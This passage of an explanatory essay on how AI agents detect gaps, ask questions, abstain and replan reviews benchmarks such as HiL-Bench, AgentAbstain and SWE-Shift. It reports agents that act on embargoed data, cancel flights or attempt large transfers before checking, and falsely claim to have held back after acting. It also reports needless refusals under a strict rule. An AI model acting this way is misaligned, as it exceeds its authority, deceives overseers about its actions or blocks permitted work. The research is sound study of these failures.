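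Part of this collapse is arithmetic, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass and a database question has about four. If an agent finds each one independently with probability 0.61, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. At least one of three attempts then succeeds about 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39%. So an agent can spot most of what is missing and still fail most tasks. Requiring every blocker to be resolved is a harsh standard for work like the billing job, where one wrongly merged pair of accounts would be a flaw but wouldn't make the other 2,000 records useless.

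Without database access, Opus 4.6's recall on the database questions fell from 61% to 11%, so most of these blockers surface only during the work. The drop was largest for missing and ambiguous information and smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the text of the request.

Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column called economic_resilience, even though the notes it was given stated that the column did not exist in the production database. Opus 4.6 was more likely to realise that it was in trouble, but it did not always act on that. On database questions, it wrote that it was stuck and still submitted an answer in 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing facts. That percentage comes from only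 20 runs, in which it had no one to ask.

### Training, newer models and an obliging colleague

The same researchers tried to train this skill in a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a numerical reward strengthens whatever worked. The model gained 0.3 for each question that hit a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. After 120 training tasks in one domain, its precision, recall and success rate all improved on 30 tasks it had not seen. A model trained only on database questions also got better at asking during coding tasks, and vice versa.

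This reward sets a low threshold for asking questions. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$, so a question raises the expected reward if its chance of finding one exceeds $0.1/0.65$, or about 15%. A busy manager might prefer a higher threshold.

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. It might instead have learned something cruder, because every task in both domains has something missing and the same simulated colleague to ask. The improvement in precision is evidence against this, but a test on tasks with nothing missing would be more convincing.

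Newer models do far better. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, Grok 4.7 at 76.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. These appear to be pass@3 percentages over both domains. Opus 4.6 is listed at 38.3 but scored 24% overall in the original results, so something about the tasks or the set-up must have changed. Even so, the best score is now about twice that of Opus 4.6, apparently under the same conditions. By the arithmetic above, a score of 80% would mean finding roughly four in five blockers on each attempt.

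The harness may matter as well. The original results all came from one harness, SWE-agent. In a follow-up, Trinh, Luu and colleagues point out that complete agent products such as Claude Code and Codex have developed since. If an extra editing tool can change how much an agent notices, the agent's score reflects both the model and the harness.

The simulated colleague is also unusually helpful. The agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available, and that person answers at once, has an exact answer for every blocker on the list, and doesn't get annoyed. The simulation does miss some questions, and in validation it recognised 91% of the relevant ones. The office manager, by contrast, might not know whether two accounts are branches of one business, might answer a slightly different question, or might mention the email setting when asked about something else. HiL-Bench measures whether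 an agent spots a gap that has a known answer, so it can't show how the agent would handle a reply like "not sure, what do the invoices say?"

### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

Every task in HiL-Bench is missing some information, so the agent always has something worth asking. Real users often supply everything the agent needs, and an agent that still asks them questions is doing so without having recognised a gap.

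*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software bug reports that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer summary of each. An agent then received either the full report or the summary, chosen at random, and could ask questions. An agent that ignored the difference would be right half the time about whether to ask.

Most of the models scored close to 50%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked about anything, however strongly the instructions encouraged it, and scored exactly 50%. Llama 3.1 70B, when told to check carefully that it had all the information, asked questions about 95% of the complete reports. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 89%, but only when the instructions said that asking was critical to success. With a neutral instruction, it scored 74% and asked nothing about 44% of the incomplete reports. These models date from 2024 and 2025,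 so the scores are out of date, but they show how much a model's apparent judgement can depend on the wording of its instructions.

Requiring agents to ask questions raised their success on the vague reports by up to 74% compared with runs in which they could not ask. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. The Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Qwen also had trouble using the answers. After the simulated user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway, and it solved slightly fewer of those tasks than the ones where it had not asked for locations.

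The summaries were probably easier to recognise as incomplete than ordinary vague requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally incomplete bug reports had more code snippets, error messages and half-finished thoughts than the summaries did. A report full of technical detail can look complete while lacking a fact the agent needs. The study also counted only questions in the agent's first three turns, so it tests how well an agent reads a request and provides little evidence about what the agent notices late in a task.

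### Pairs of tasks with one difference

AgentAbstain tests both kinds of error and includes problems that arise midway. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do the job. In the other, a single change to the request, the data or the tools gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. This reason is visible from the start in 166 pairs and appears only after the agent has started acting in the other 97.

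Under paired accuracy, an agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability $a$ gets both right with probability $a(1-a)$, which is at most 25%. If the task involves changing something, such as sending a message or deleting a file, the record of tool calls and the agent's final message must both be right.

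Across 17 models, paired accuracy ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models did the job in 81% of the cases where they should have, and held back in 59% of the cases that called for it. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something than when it would only produce a bad report.

A low score can mean that a model fails to tell the two versions apart, or that it can tell them apart but is too keen to act. Liu and colleagues separate these with a measure from signal detection theory,

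$$d' = z(H) - z(F) ,$$

where $H$ is the share of should-stop tasks on which the agent stops, $F$ is the share of should-act tasks on which it stops needlessly, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have almost the same $d'$, at 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 is much readier to act.

Instructions mostly change how readily an agent stops. The researchers added a strict rule telling agents to check the request and the tool results, and to refuse or ask if anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had been too eager to act, and the rule raised its paired accuracy from 40% to 63%. Opus 4.7's correct stops rose from 79% to 93%, but its needless stops rose from 19% to 41% and its paired accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. Its $d'$ barely changed, so the rule made it more cautious without making it much better at judging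 when caution was needed.

### Proceeding after the warning

For problems that emerge at runtime, Liu and colleagues identified where in each log the warning sign first appeared. The agents correctly held back in 63% of 1,637 runs. In 74% of the failures, the agent acted after the sign had appeared in a tool result. In 23% the sign never appeared, and in 3% the agent acted before it appeared.

The researchers describe this as mostly a failure of compliance, not of awareness. The logs don't fully support that claim, because they show only that the text was in the model's context. Some agents clearly did understand it. GPT-5.4 opened a file labelled confidential and embargoed at the top, remarked on both restrictions, and then wrote up the contents as what it called an internal-style brief. In ClashBench, a test of conflicts over shared resources, some agents also recognise a conflict and interfere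 anyway.

In another task, location records put a user at two places about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes. None of the models the researchers examined questioned this, and some relied on a verification tool that checked only the timestamps. The models had the evidence but apparently saw no problem. It isn't obvious that there was one, since the implied speed is about 42 kilometres per hour, which is impossible on foot but normal in a car. Some models suggested that the user was in transit. The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of its planted problems a careful person would also miss or accept.

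Liu and colleagues describe a rarer failure, post-hoc abstention, in which an agent carries out the action and then claims to have held back. It occurred in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it in roughly one in ten of the runs that involved changing something. If the billing agent ran the import and then said it hadn't, the manager would be worse off than if the agent had admitted the mistake, because nobody would prepare for the replies from 2,000 puzzled customers.

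Other agents noticed a problem only after acting. In one task, the user wanted a flight cancelled and rebooked under contradictory conditions, and seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. A record of outcomes can also make an agent look more careful than it was. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account, and the transfers failed only because the account held $4,825.33.

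### Whether the moment of discovery matters

The results of HiL-Bench and AgentAbstain seem to conflict on whether it matters when a problem becomes visible. In HiL-Bench, an agent that cannot explore misses most of the gaps. In AgentAbstain, agents showed no detectable difference in how well they handled problems visible at the start and those visible only at runtime, though the type of problem mattered a lot.

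| Type of problem | When visible at the start | When it emerges at runtime | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability | No available tool can do the job | A tool the job depends on keeps failing | 61% |
| Serious consequences | A drastic request, with no sign that the user has weighed it | Tool results reveal a risk | 46% |
| Lack of information | A detail is missing or an instruction is ambiguous | Sources disagree | 40% |
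| Contradiction | Two requirements cannot both hold | (no such tasks) | 33% |

The two findings concern different steps. Removing the database in HiL-Bench stops the evidence from appearing, and better judgement cannot make up for that. In AgentAbstain, agents always have their tools, and the warning sign appeared in more than 90% of runtime cases, so these cases mainly test whether the agent recognises the sign and acts on it.

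Contradictions are the clearest example of problems that are easy to find but hard to recognise. Without the database, Opus 4.6 could still find them better than other blockers, since both halves of the contradiction are often in the request. Yet they have the lowest average in AgentAbstain, where agents completed the task in 90% of the sound versions but held back in only 41% of the contradictory ones.

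The average for runtime problems also hides a wide spread. Paired accuracy was about 55% for failing tools and for emerging risks, but 28% for sources that disagree, the lowest of all eight scenarios in the benchmark. The study had only three kinds of runtime problem and five kinds visible at the start, so a modest effect of timing could easily go undetected. It also couldn't test anything like the manager's change of mind on Thursday afternoon, because every problem was in place before the agent began and only the agent's own actions changed anything after that.

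The most likely reason for the spread is that some problems are more obvious than others. A failing tool returns an error message. When two sources disagree, each returns a normal-looking result, and the agent sees the problem only if it compares them. The billing agent will find it hard to overlook the export job, because it can't get a clean copy from the database. The duplicate accounts are easier to miss, since each record looks valid until the agent compares them.

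## Changing the plan during the work

By Wednesday evening, the billing agent has found that it cannot take its next step, making a clean copy of the customer table, while the accounts team's export job is running. It now has to decide which parts of its plan still make sense and how long to spend deciding.

### Plans and goals

A plan is the set of steps an agent has settled on to reach its goal, including steps it has yet to work out. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) distinguishes plans from recipes, which are methods an agent knows but may never use. The billing agent might know four ways to copy a database, but only the one it has adopted is part of its plan. An agent committed to a plan follows it by default, without comparing it with the alternatives before every step.

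Copying last night's backup instead of the live table is replanning, because the goal stays the same. If the agent moved only the records it could reach and decided that these were what the manager meant by "the customer records", it would be reinterpreting the goal, which changes what counts as success. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the result would still pass the specification's test, which here requires a correct record in the new system for every customer.

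An agent can slip from one to the other without noticing. For example, last night's backup doesn't contain today's changes of address. If the agent forgets to add them before it finishes, it has settled for outdated records.

Sometimes the goal was unclear from the start. Suppose the agent learns that the new system stores past invoices separately, and has to decide whether a correct record includes them. Either reading is defensible, so choosing one clarifies the goal rather than replacing it, but the agent should tell the manager which one it chose.

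### Why a plan should resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of why people make plans treats intentions as parts of larger plans that shape later reasoning (Bratman 1987). The 1988 paper turns this theory into a design for an artificial agent.

The argument starts from the fact that thinking takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from. A plan reduces the thinking needed by giving the agent a specific problem to work on, ruling out options that conflict with what it has already decided, and letting it assume that it will do what it intends. An agent that constantly reopens its plan loses these benefits, so a plan should be stable, meaning that the agent does not readily reconsider it.

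Agents can't foresee everything, so detailed plans for the distant future are often wasted effort. Bratman and colleagues conclude that plans should be partial as well. In their example, someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for a book, but they can still plan to buy it, because they may pay by card. In the same way, the export job rules out a plan to copy the live table at 6 p.m., but not a plan to "get a copy of the customer table by tonight."

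A stable plan can also keep an agent committed to a mistake. The 1988 design filters out options that conflict with the plan, so it includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders anyway. The override can go right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Thinking again would change the plan | Thinking again would leave the plan as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Override triggers | The agent gets a better plan, at the cost of the time spent | The agent wastes time |
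| Override does not trigger | The agent misses a better plan | The agent saves time |

Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the override has to take much less work than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. The override will therefore make mistakes. If it could always predict what deliberation would conclude, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

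Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its plan when a conflicting option looks valuable enough on a single dimension that takes almost no effort to assess. Suppose you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and a favourite artist then announces a concert near your home. You know immediately that you like the artist, and that is enough to reconsider the trip before working out the hotel refund, though you may still decide to go. For the billing agent, an easily checked trigger might be anything that sends a message outside the firm. Someone has to choose these triggers in advance, so they can miss cases just as instructions can, but a broad trigger covers many events that nobody listed.

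### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how quickly its surroundings change. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured this in a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

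The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. Cautious agents could do better in a fast-changing world, where the bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared. Which agents did better also depended on how long planning took, since caution takes more time when planning is slow. Bold agents improved if they replanned when they saw their target vanish, which is a simple form of override.

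A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each action carries a small probability $q$ of a change that ruins the plan, a check costs as much time as $k$ actions, and the agent checks every $n$ actions. A ruinous change falls on average halfway between two checks, so it wastes about $n/2$ actions. The cost per action is then

$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{qn}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } n = \sqrt{2k/q}.$$

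If a check takes two actions and a ruinous change occurs once in 100 actions, the agent should check every 20 actions. If such changes occur four times as often, it should check every 10. The formula applies only when a late discovery wastes nothing but time. It doesn't cover the import, which would email 2,000 customers, so the agent should check the import's settings immediately before running it, regardless of the schedule.

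Language models read every tool result anyway, but reconsidering the plan after each one takes time and can make an agent miss a deadline. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, where the clock keeps running while the model thinks. Some tasks have deadlines. In one, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The table shows how often GPT-5 succeeded at three levels of reasoning effort.

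| Reasoning effort | Long sequences of actions | Adapting to events | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

More thinking helped with long sequences of actions and with adapting to events, but it made GPT-5 miss more deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the model spent generating text, GPT-5's score on deadline tasks at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. These models are from 2025, and faster ones may miss fewer deadlines, but Bratman's premise applies to language models too.

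Froger and colleagues give an example of the tasks in the column on adapting to events. The user is due to view a property with a friend, and tells the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The user has foreseen the change and specified the response, so the task is easier than one where the agent discovers something midway that nobody mentioned. Even so, GPT-5 at high effort did much worse on these tasks than on long sequences of actions.

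### Monitoring, branching and replanning

An agent can monitor the conditions its plan depends on, but it only needs to watch a condition if a remaining step requires it and no remaining step before that one will bring it about. Before the import, for example, the billing agent needs the new system to be running and its login to be valid. The agent will create the import file itself, so it only needs to start checking that the file exists after that.

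Without monitoring, a plan can fail unnoticed. Wang and colleagues' *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives an example in which someone renames database columns while an agent is working. The agent keeps writing queries based on the old schema, and some return wrong results without an error. But monitoring covers only the conditions someone thought to watch, and as McCarthy's rowboat example showed, nobody can list every condition that matters.

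An agent can also plan branches in advance. Cariani mentions someone who plans a bike route in case the weekend is dry and a museum visit in case it rains. The billing agent could decide on Tuesday to use the live table if it is free and the backup if it isn't, which would let it switch immediately. But branches multiply. Ten independent yes-or-no questions give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, most of which will never arise, and nobody can plan a branch for a surprise they haven't conceived of.

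The most flexible option is for the agent to drop the remaining steps, check the current state and plan a new route to the same goal. Replanning can handle surprises, but it takes time, and the agent may have little to spare. Bratman and colleagues noted that early replanning programs were designed as if the world would not change while they replanned. If the export job finishes while the billing agent is planning an elaborate way around it, the new plan is out of date before the agent starts it.

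These methods work well together. The agent can plan branches for the few events it expects, monitor what its next irreversible action depends on, and replan when neither is enough. To replan, it needs to know the current state accurately, including which of its earlier conclusions still hold.

### Learning a fact and learning of a change

When an agent learns a new fact, the conclusions it can keep depend on whether the fact was already true or has just become true. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argue that the two cases need different rules. Revision incorporates new information about a world that has not changed, while update brings a description up to date after the world changes, as when a firm raises an employee's salary by 5%.

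Suppose the billing agent has concluded from the invoices that exactly one of two doubtful accounts, A and B, is active, but doesn't know which. It then learns that A is active. What it should conclude about B depends on how A came to be active.

| What the agent thought possible | If A was active all along | If someone has just activated A |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is active | Only A is active | Only A is active |
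| Only B is active | Ruled out | Both are active |

In the first case, the agent can conclude that B is inactive, but in the second it has learned nothing about B. If it treats the new fact as an old one, it may archive B while a customer is using the account.

In general, let $W$ be the set of situations the agent considers possible, and let $M$ be the set of situations in which the new fact is true. If the two sets overlap, revision keeps the overlap,

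$$W_{\text{revised}} = W \cap M .$$

Update takes each possible situation in turn, asks how it would look after the smallest change that makes the new fact true, and collects the answers:

$$W_{\text{updated}} = \bigcup_{w \in W} \text{closest}(w, M) .$$

Here $\text{closest}(w, M)$ means the situations in $M$ that differ least from $w$. Revision can rule out a situation the agent had considered possible, while update replaces each such situation with the ones in $M$ closest to it.

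The difference also affects work the agent has already done. If A was active on Tuesday and the agent's note recorded it as inactive, the note was wrong, and so was anything the agent based on it. The agent should also trust the source of that note less. If someone activated A on Thursday, Wednesday's work was right when the agent did it, and the agent only has to update the affected parts.

An agent that finds an active account where it expected an inactive one, for example, may not know whether its notes were wrong or somebody has changed the account. A modification date would often settle the question. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) showed that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. Distinguishing an error from a change can still help an agent decide what to check before discarding or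 reusing earlier work.

### One saved state, two continuations

If an agent fails after something changes, it might have failed anyway. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing two continuations of the same work. A coding agent starts on a repair, and at a chosen point the researchers save its history, files and tools. They then restore that state twice, leaving the clean continuation undisturbed and introducing a change that matters to the task in the shifted one.

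The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change.

| Kind of change | What happens |
|---|---|
| User's code | The user adds valid code where the agent is working |
| User's interface | A public interface or data format changes |
| Direct collaborator | A colleague changes the target code or something it uses directly |
| Indirect collaborator | A colleague changes something the target code depends on at one remove |
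| Runtime and resources | A process, lock, port or cache changes |
| Tools and sessions | A login, permission or tool format changes, so earlier calls no longer work |
| External effects | An operation's real outcome differs from what its response suggested |
| Disclosure | An existing constraint becomes visible |
| Corrective feedback | New evidence corrects an earlier belief or piece of code |
| Goal revision | Someone with the authority to do so changes the goal |
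| Stale evidence | A result describes an earlier state |
| Misbound evidence | A result belongs to another request, branch or session |

The first seven are mostly changes in the world, which call for update. Disclosure, corrective feedback and the two evidence problems mostly concern what the agent knows about a fixed task. Huang and colleagues cite Katsuno and Mendelzon for this distinction. Goal revision goes beyond replanning because the agent has to adopt a new goal.

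Each change had to be one that could make an otherwise successful run fail if the agent ignored it, and the researchers confirmed that the agent could recover in at least one way using its own tools. They introduced each change at nine points, from early to late, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations per system.

A pair counts as a success if both continuations succeed. An agent that has already finished the task correctly before the change arrives also gets credit. If $C$, $S$ and $P$ equal 1 for success in the clean continuation, success in the shifted continuation and an early finish, the score for one pair is

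$$K = \max(C \times S,\; P) .$$

The researchers also report retention, the share of clean successes where the shifted continuation also succeeded. All 17 systems did worse after the change. Here are seven of them.

| System | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
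| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23% | 1.16% | 0.90% | 6.02% |

GPT-6 Astra started with the most successes but kept fewer than a third of them. Kimi-K2.6 started with far fewer and kept a slightly larger share.

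Some of this is chance. GPT-6 Astra sometimes failed the clean continuation but succeeded with the change, and these pairs account for about 4.5 percentage points of its shifted successes. Huang and colleagues did not control the randomness in the models' responses. A second clean continuation from each saved state would show how many successes disappear when nothing changes. Chance makes retention look worse than it should, but it can't explain why the average fell from 67% to 25%.

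The averages also combine very different results. Kimi-K3 reached 63.5% paired success on changes to the user's code, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.3% when a collaborator changed an indirect dependency. But all 17 systems scored zero on tool and session changes and on stale evidence, and 16 of them scored zero on changes to runtime and resources.

### Timing, old history and larger budgets

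The strongest systems did worse when the change came later. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was about 20 points lower over the last three change points than over the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1's was about 15 points lower. This is probably because the agent has by then done more work that relies on the old situation. But some weaker systems did slightly better with late changes, and GLM-5.3-Flash gained about 3 points. The researchers set each change point by counting actions in a reference solution, so two agents could be at quite different stages when the same change arrived.

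Huang and colleagues then tested three kinds of help on five systems, not including GPT-6 Astra. They first notified each system that something had changed, then added a read-only view of the current state, and finally also removed all dialogue from before the change. Together, these raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 points. Removing the old dialogue added the most in four of the five systems.

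This suggests that an agent's own history can mislead it. Even after the agent gets a fresh view of the state, the transcript keeps old file contents and conclusions that were correct when the agent recorded them. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing history, because the agents already had the notice and the fresh view. It also kept the task and its requirements available, whereas an ordinary reset could lose an instruction from early in the conversation. Even with all three kinds of help, no system in this group scored above 17.54%.

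A larger token budget helped less. Each continuation normally had a million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each doubling up to four million added between 0.8 and 2.7 points. Going from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total, so most of the remaining failures didn't come from running out of tokens.

### What the strict checks count as failure

An agent succeeded only if it passed every applicable check, so these scores don't by themselves show that agents can't adapt. The code had to work, and the agent had to preserve other people's valid changes, avoid forbidden effects and keep to the current goal. After a change, it had to make an approved observation of the new state before its first edit, complete any required recovery steps, and look again after its last edit.

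As with the blockers in HiL-Bench, having to get everything right lowers scores quickly. An agent that passed each of eight independent checks 85% of the time would pass all eight only 27% of the time. The real checks aren't independent, and not all of them apply to every scenario. But the shifted continuations were marked on recovery and observation checks that didn't apply to the clean ones, so stricter marking may explain part of the fall.

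Huang and colleagues published detailed records of 24 cases involving GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed 20 of them after the change, but passed the task check in nine of those 20.

Some of these nine are serious failures. In a case from Django, a web framework, a collaborator had added a shared rule for when the software may combine two operations. The agent first used the rule, then deleted it. All 39 original tests passed, but other code that relied on the rule would have broken. In a case from Fluentd, a tool for collecting logs, the repaired code accepted a confirmation from a process that had already been replaced.

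Other failures are more debatable. In one case, the agent had to add a component to the version report of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. After a reviewer's correction, it put the component in the right place, but it also added a test. Many engineers would have welcomed the test, but it was outside the allowed scope, so the agent failed. In another case built on the same repair, the agent restored access to current evidence but didn't fetch it before editing. Its code was correct, but it had skipped a required check, and next time the old evidence might be wrong.

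The zeros should be read with similar caution. Paired success requires the clean continuation to succeed too, unless the agent finishes early. In the four published cases on tool changes and stale evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol failed both continuations, so its zeros there can't be attributed to the change alone. The researchers had a working recovery for each scenario, so all of them were solvable. But when 17 systems of such different ability all score zero, the cause may be a step that none of them habitually takes, and a single instruction might fix that more easily than a better model would.

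### When the user's edit is wrong

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, also changed code while agents were repairing it, but scored only whether the final code passed its tests. They found that the user had made such edits in 59% of a collection of real coding sessions.

The simulated user makes a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the task. The edit alone doesn't solve the task, and the reference repair alone does. The two together fail, so an agent can't succeed by leaving the edit in place and adding the reference repair. The edit arrives with a message when the agent reaches the relevant code, and the system may try to apply it up to three times.

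Across 200 tasks, the average success rate of nine models fell by 7.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. As a control, the researchers tried helpful edits that didn't solve the task, and the average over seven models barely changed. So the interruption itself did little harm, and the conflict caused the difficulty.

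When a model failed a task it had previously solved, it had usually left the user's conflicting code in place. This accounted for 63.3% of such failures overall, but only 17.2% of Opus 4.8's. Opus more often replaced the code with something that was also wrong.

The strongest models lost much less in SWE-Touch than in SWE-Shift, though the two studies tested different models. In SWE-Touch, the goal stays the same and the agent only has to pass the original tests. In SWE-Shift, the change often adds something that the original tests don't cover. Strong models handled visible changes to code fairly well in both, and did much worse when they had to renew their evidence or adjust to a new session. Even with code, longer tasks may be harder. On a set of 25 longer tasks, Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8, although these figures are rough because each task was run only twice.

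The two benchmarks also reward opposite responses to a user's edit. Agents in SWE-Shift have to preserve valid code that the user adds, while agents in SWE-Touch have to undo or work around an edit that conflicts with the request. An agent can't do well on both by always deferring to the user or always restoring its own version. It has to work out whether the edit is compatible with the task. If the office manager changed the import file in a way that contradicted Tuesday's request, the billing agent might not be able to tell whether the change was a mistake or a new decision, and replanning wouldn't help it find out.

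## When a question is worth asking

The office manager could resolve many of the billing agent's doubts, but every question takes some of the manager's time. To judge whether a question is worth that time, decision theorists use the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns the answer before acting.

### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) explains how to value information, using the example of a construction company bidding for a government contract. The lowest bidder wins, so the company would like to know its rivals' lowest bid. That knowledge is worth the company's expected profit if it learns the figure before bidding, minus its expected profit if it bids without knowing. If the company would bid the same amount whatever the figure turned out to be, the knowledge is worth nothing.

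For an agent choosing among actions $a$, with $U$ measuring how good the result is, a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ is worth

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] .$$

Suppose the old customer table has two address columns, and nothing in the files shows which one the firm uses for bills. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the first and a 40% chance that it is the second. The firm would lose 60 minutes if the agent chose wrong. The expected loss is $0.4 \times 60 = 24$ minutes with the first column and 36 with the second, so without an answer the agent should use the first. A correct answer would save the expected loss of 24 minutes. If asking takes five minutes, the expected net saving is 19 minutes.

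The manager might misremember. If the manager's answers are right 90% of the time, the agent still loses six minutes on average, and the answer is worth 18 minutes. If they are right only 60% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the agent does just as well by always using the first column.

Whether to ask depends as much on the stakes as on the doubt. If the agent had the same 40% chance of error but only ten minutes to lose, an answer would save four minutes on average, and the agent should guess. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would treat the two cases alike. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models estimate the value of each question. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, then estimates how each possible answer would change them. It asks the most valuable question, and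 acts once no question is worth the trouble of asking.

One test mixed guessing an animal, worth one point, with diagnosing a disease, worth ten. With a small penalty per question, this method scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the method can estimate a question's value only if the model has generated the possibilities that the answer would distinguish. It also evaluates questions one at a time, so it can miss pairs that are useful only together.

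### What a question costs

The five minutes in the example combine three burdens that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats separately: the interruption when a question arrives, the time the person spends answering, and the delay while the task is unfinished. In the paper's model, the person is available only some of the time, and an agent can search for the answer itself, do other parts of the task, or ask.

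How long a question delays an agent depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose the manager has a 25% chance of checking messages in each half-hour, so the average wait is about two hours. An agent with two hours of other records to prepare may lose no time if it asks now. If it prepares those records first and then asks, it will sit idle for about two hours. Wang and colleagues show that having other work can be a reason to ask sooner.

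Searching first may spare the manager a question, but each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is in the files at all, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failures, the next search succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 8%. The agent can also ask and keep searching, then withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The manager will still have seen the notification but won't have to write a reply.

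When several agents ask the same person questions, one agent's worthwhile question may delay a more urgent one from another. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for these conflicts cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that all the probabilities are known, so real savings could be smaller.

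Questions also differ in how much effort they take. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this effort as one unit per question, plus up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if it was hardly worth asking. When human judges compared two conversations with the same number of questions and picked one as taking more effort, their choice matched this measure 75% of the time.

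Eight models were then limited to one, two or three questions in customer-service tasks with simulated users. The limits reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13%. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking.

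A fixed limit on questions suits tasks with few gaps. The agents in this study asked an average of only 2.84 questions per task when they had no limit. In HiL-Bench, where each answer resolves one blocker, an agent limited to three questions would fail every task with four or five blockers.

Counting the minutes a manager spends on an agent's needless questions leaves out lost trust, which is harder to express in minutes. A manager who has answered ten needless questions may only skim the eleventh question, even if it is about emailing 2,000 customers. If so, the harm from a needless question includes any harm that results when the manager doesn't read a later one properly.

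### Questions a user can answer

A question is worth little if the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by having GPT-5 remove certain kinds of information from software bug reports. This cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% on a sample of 700. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

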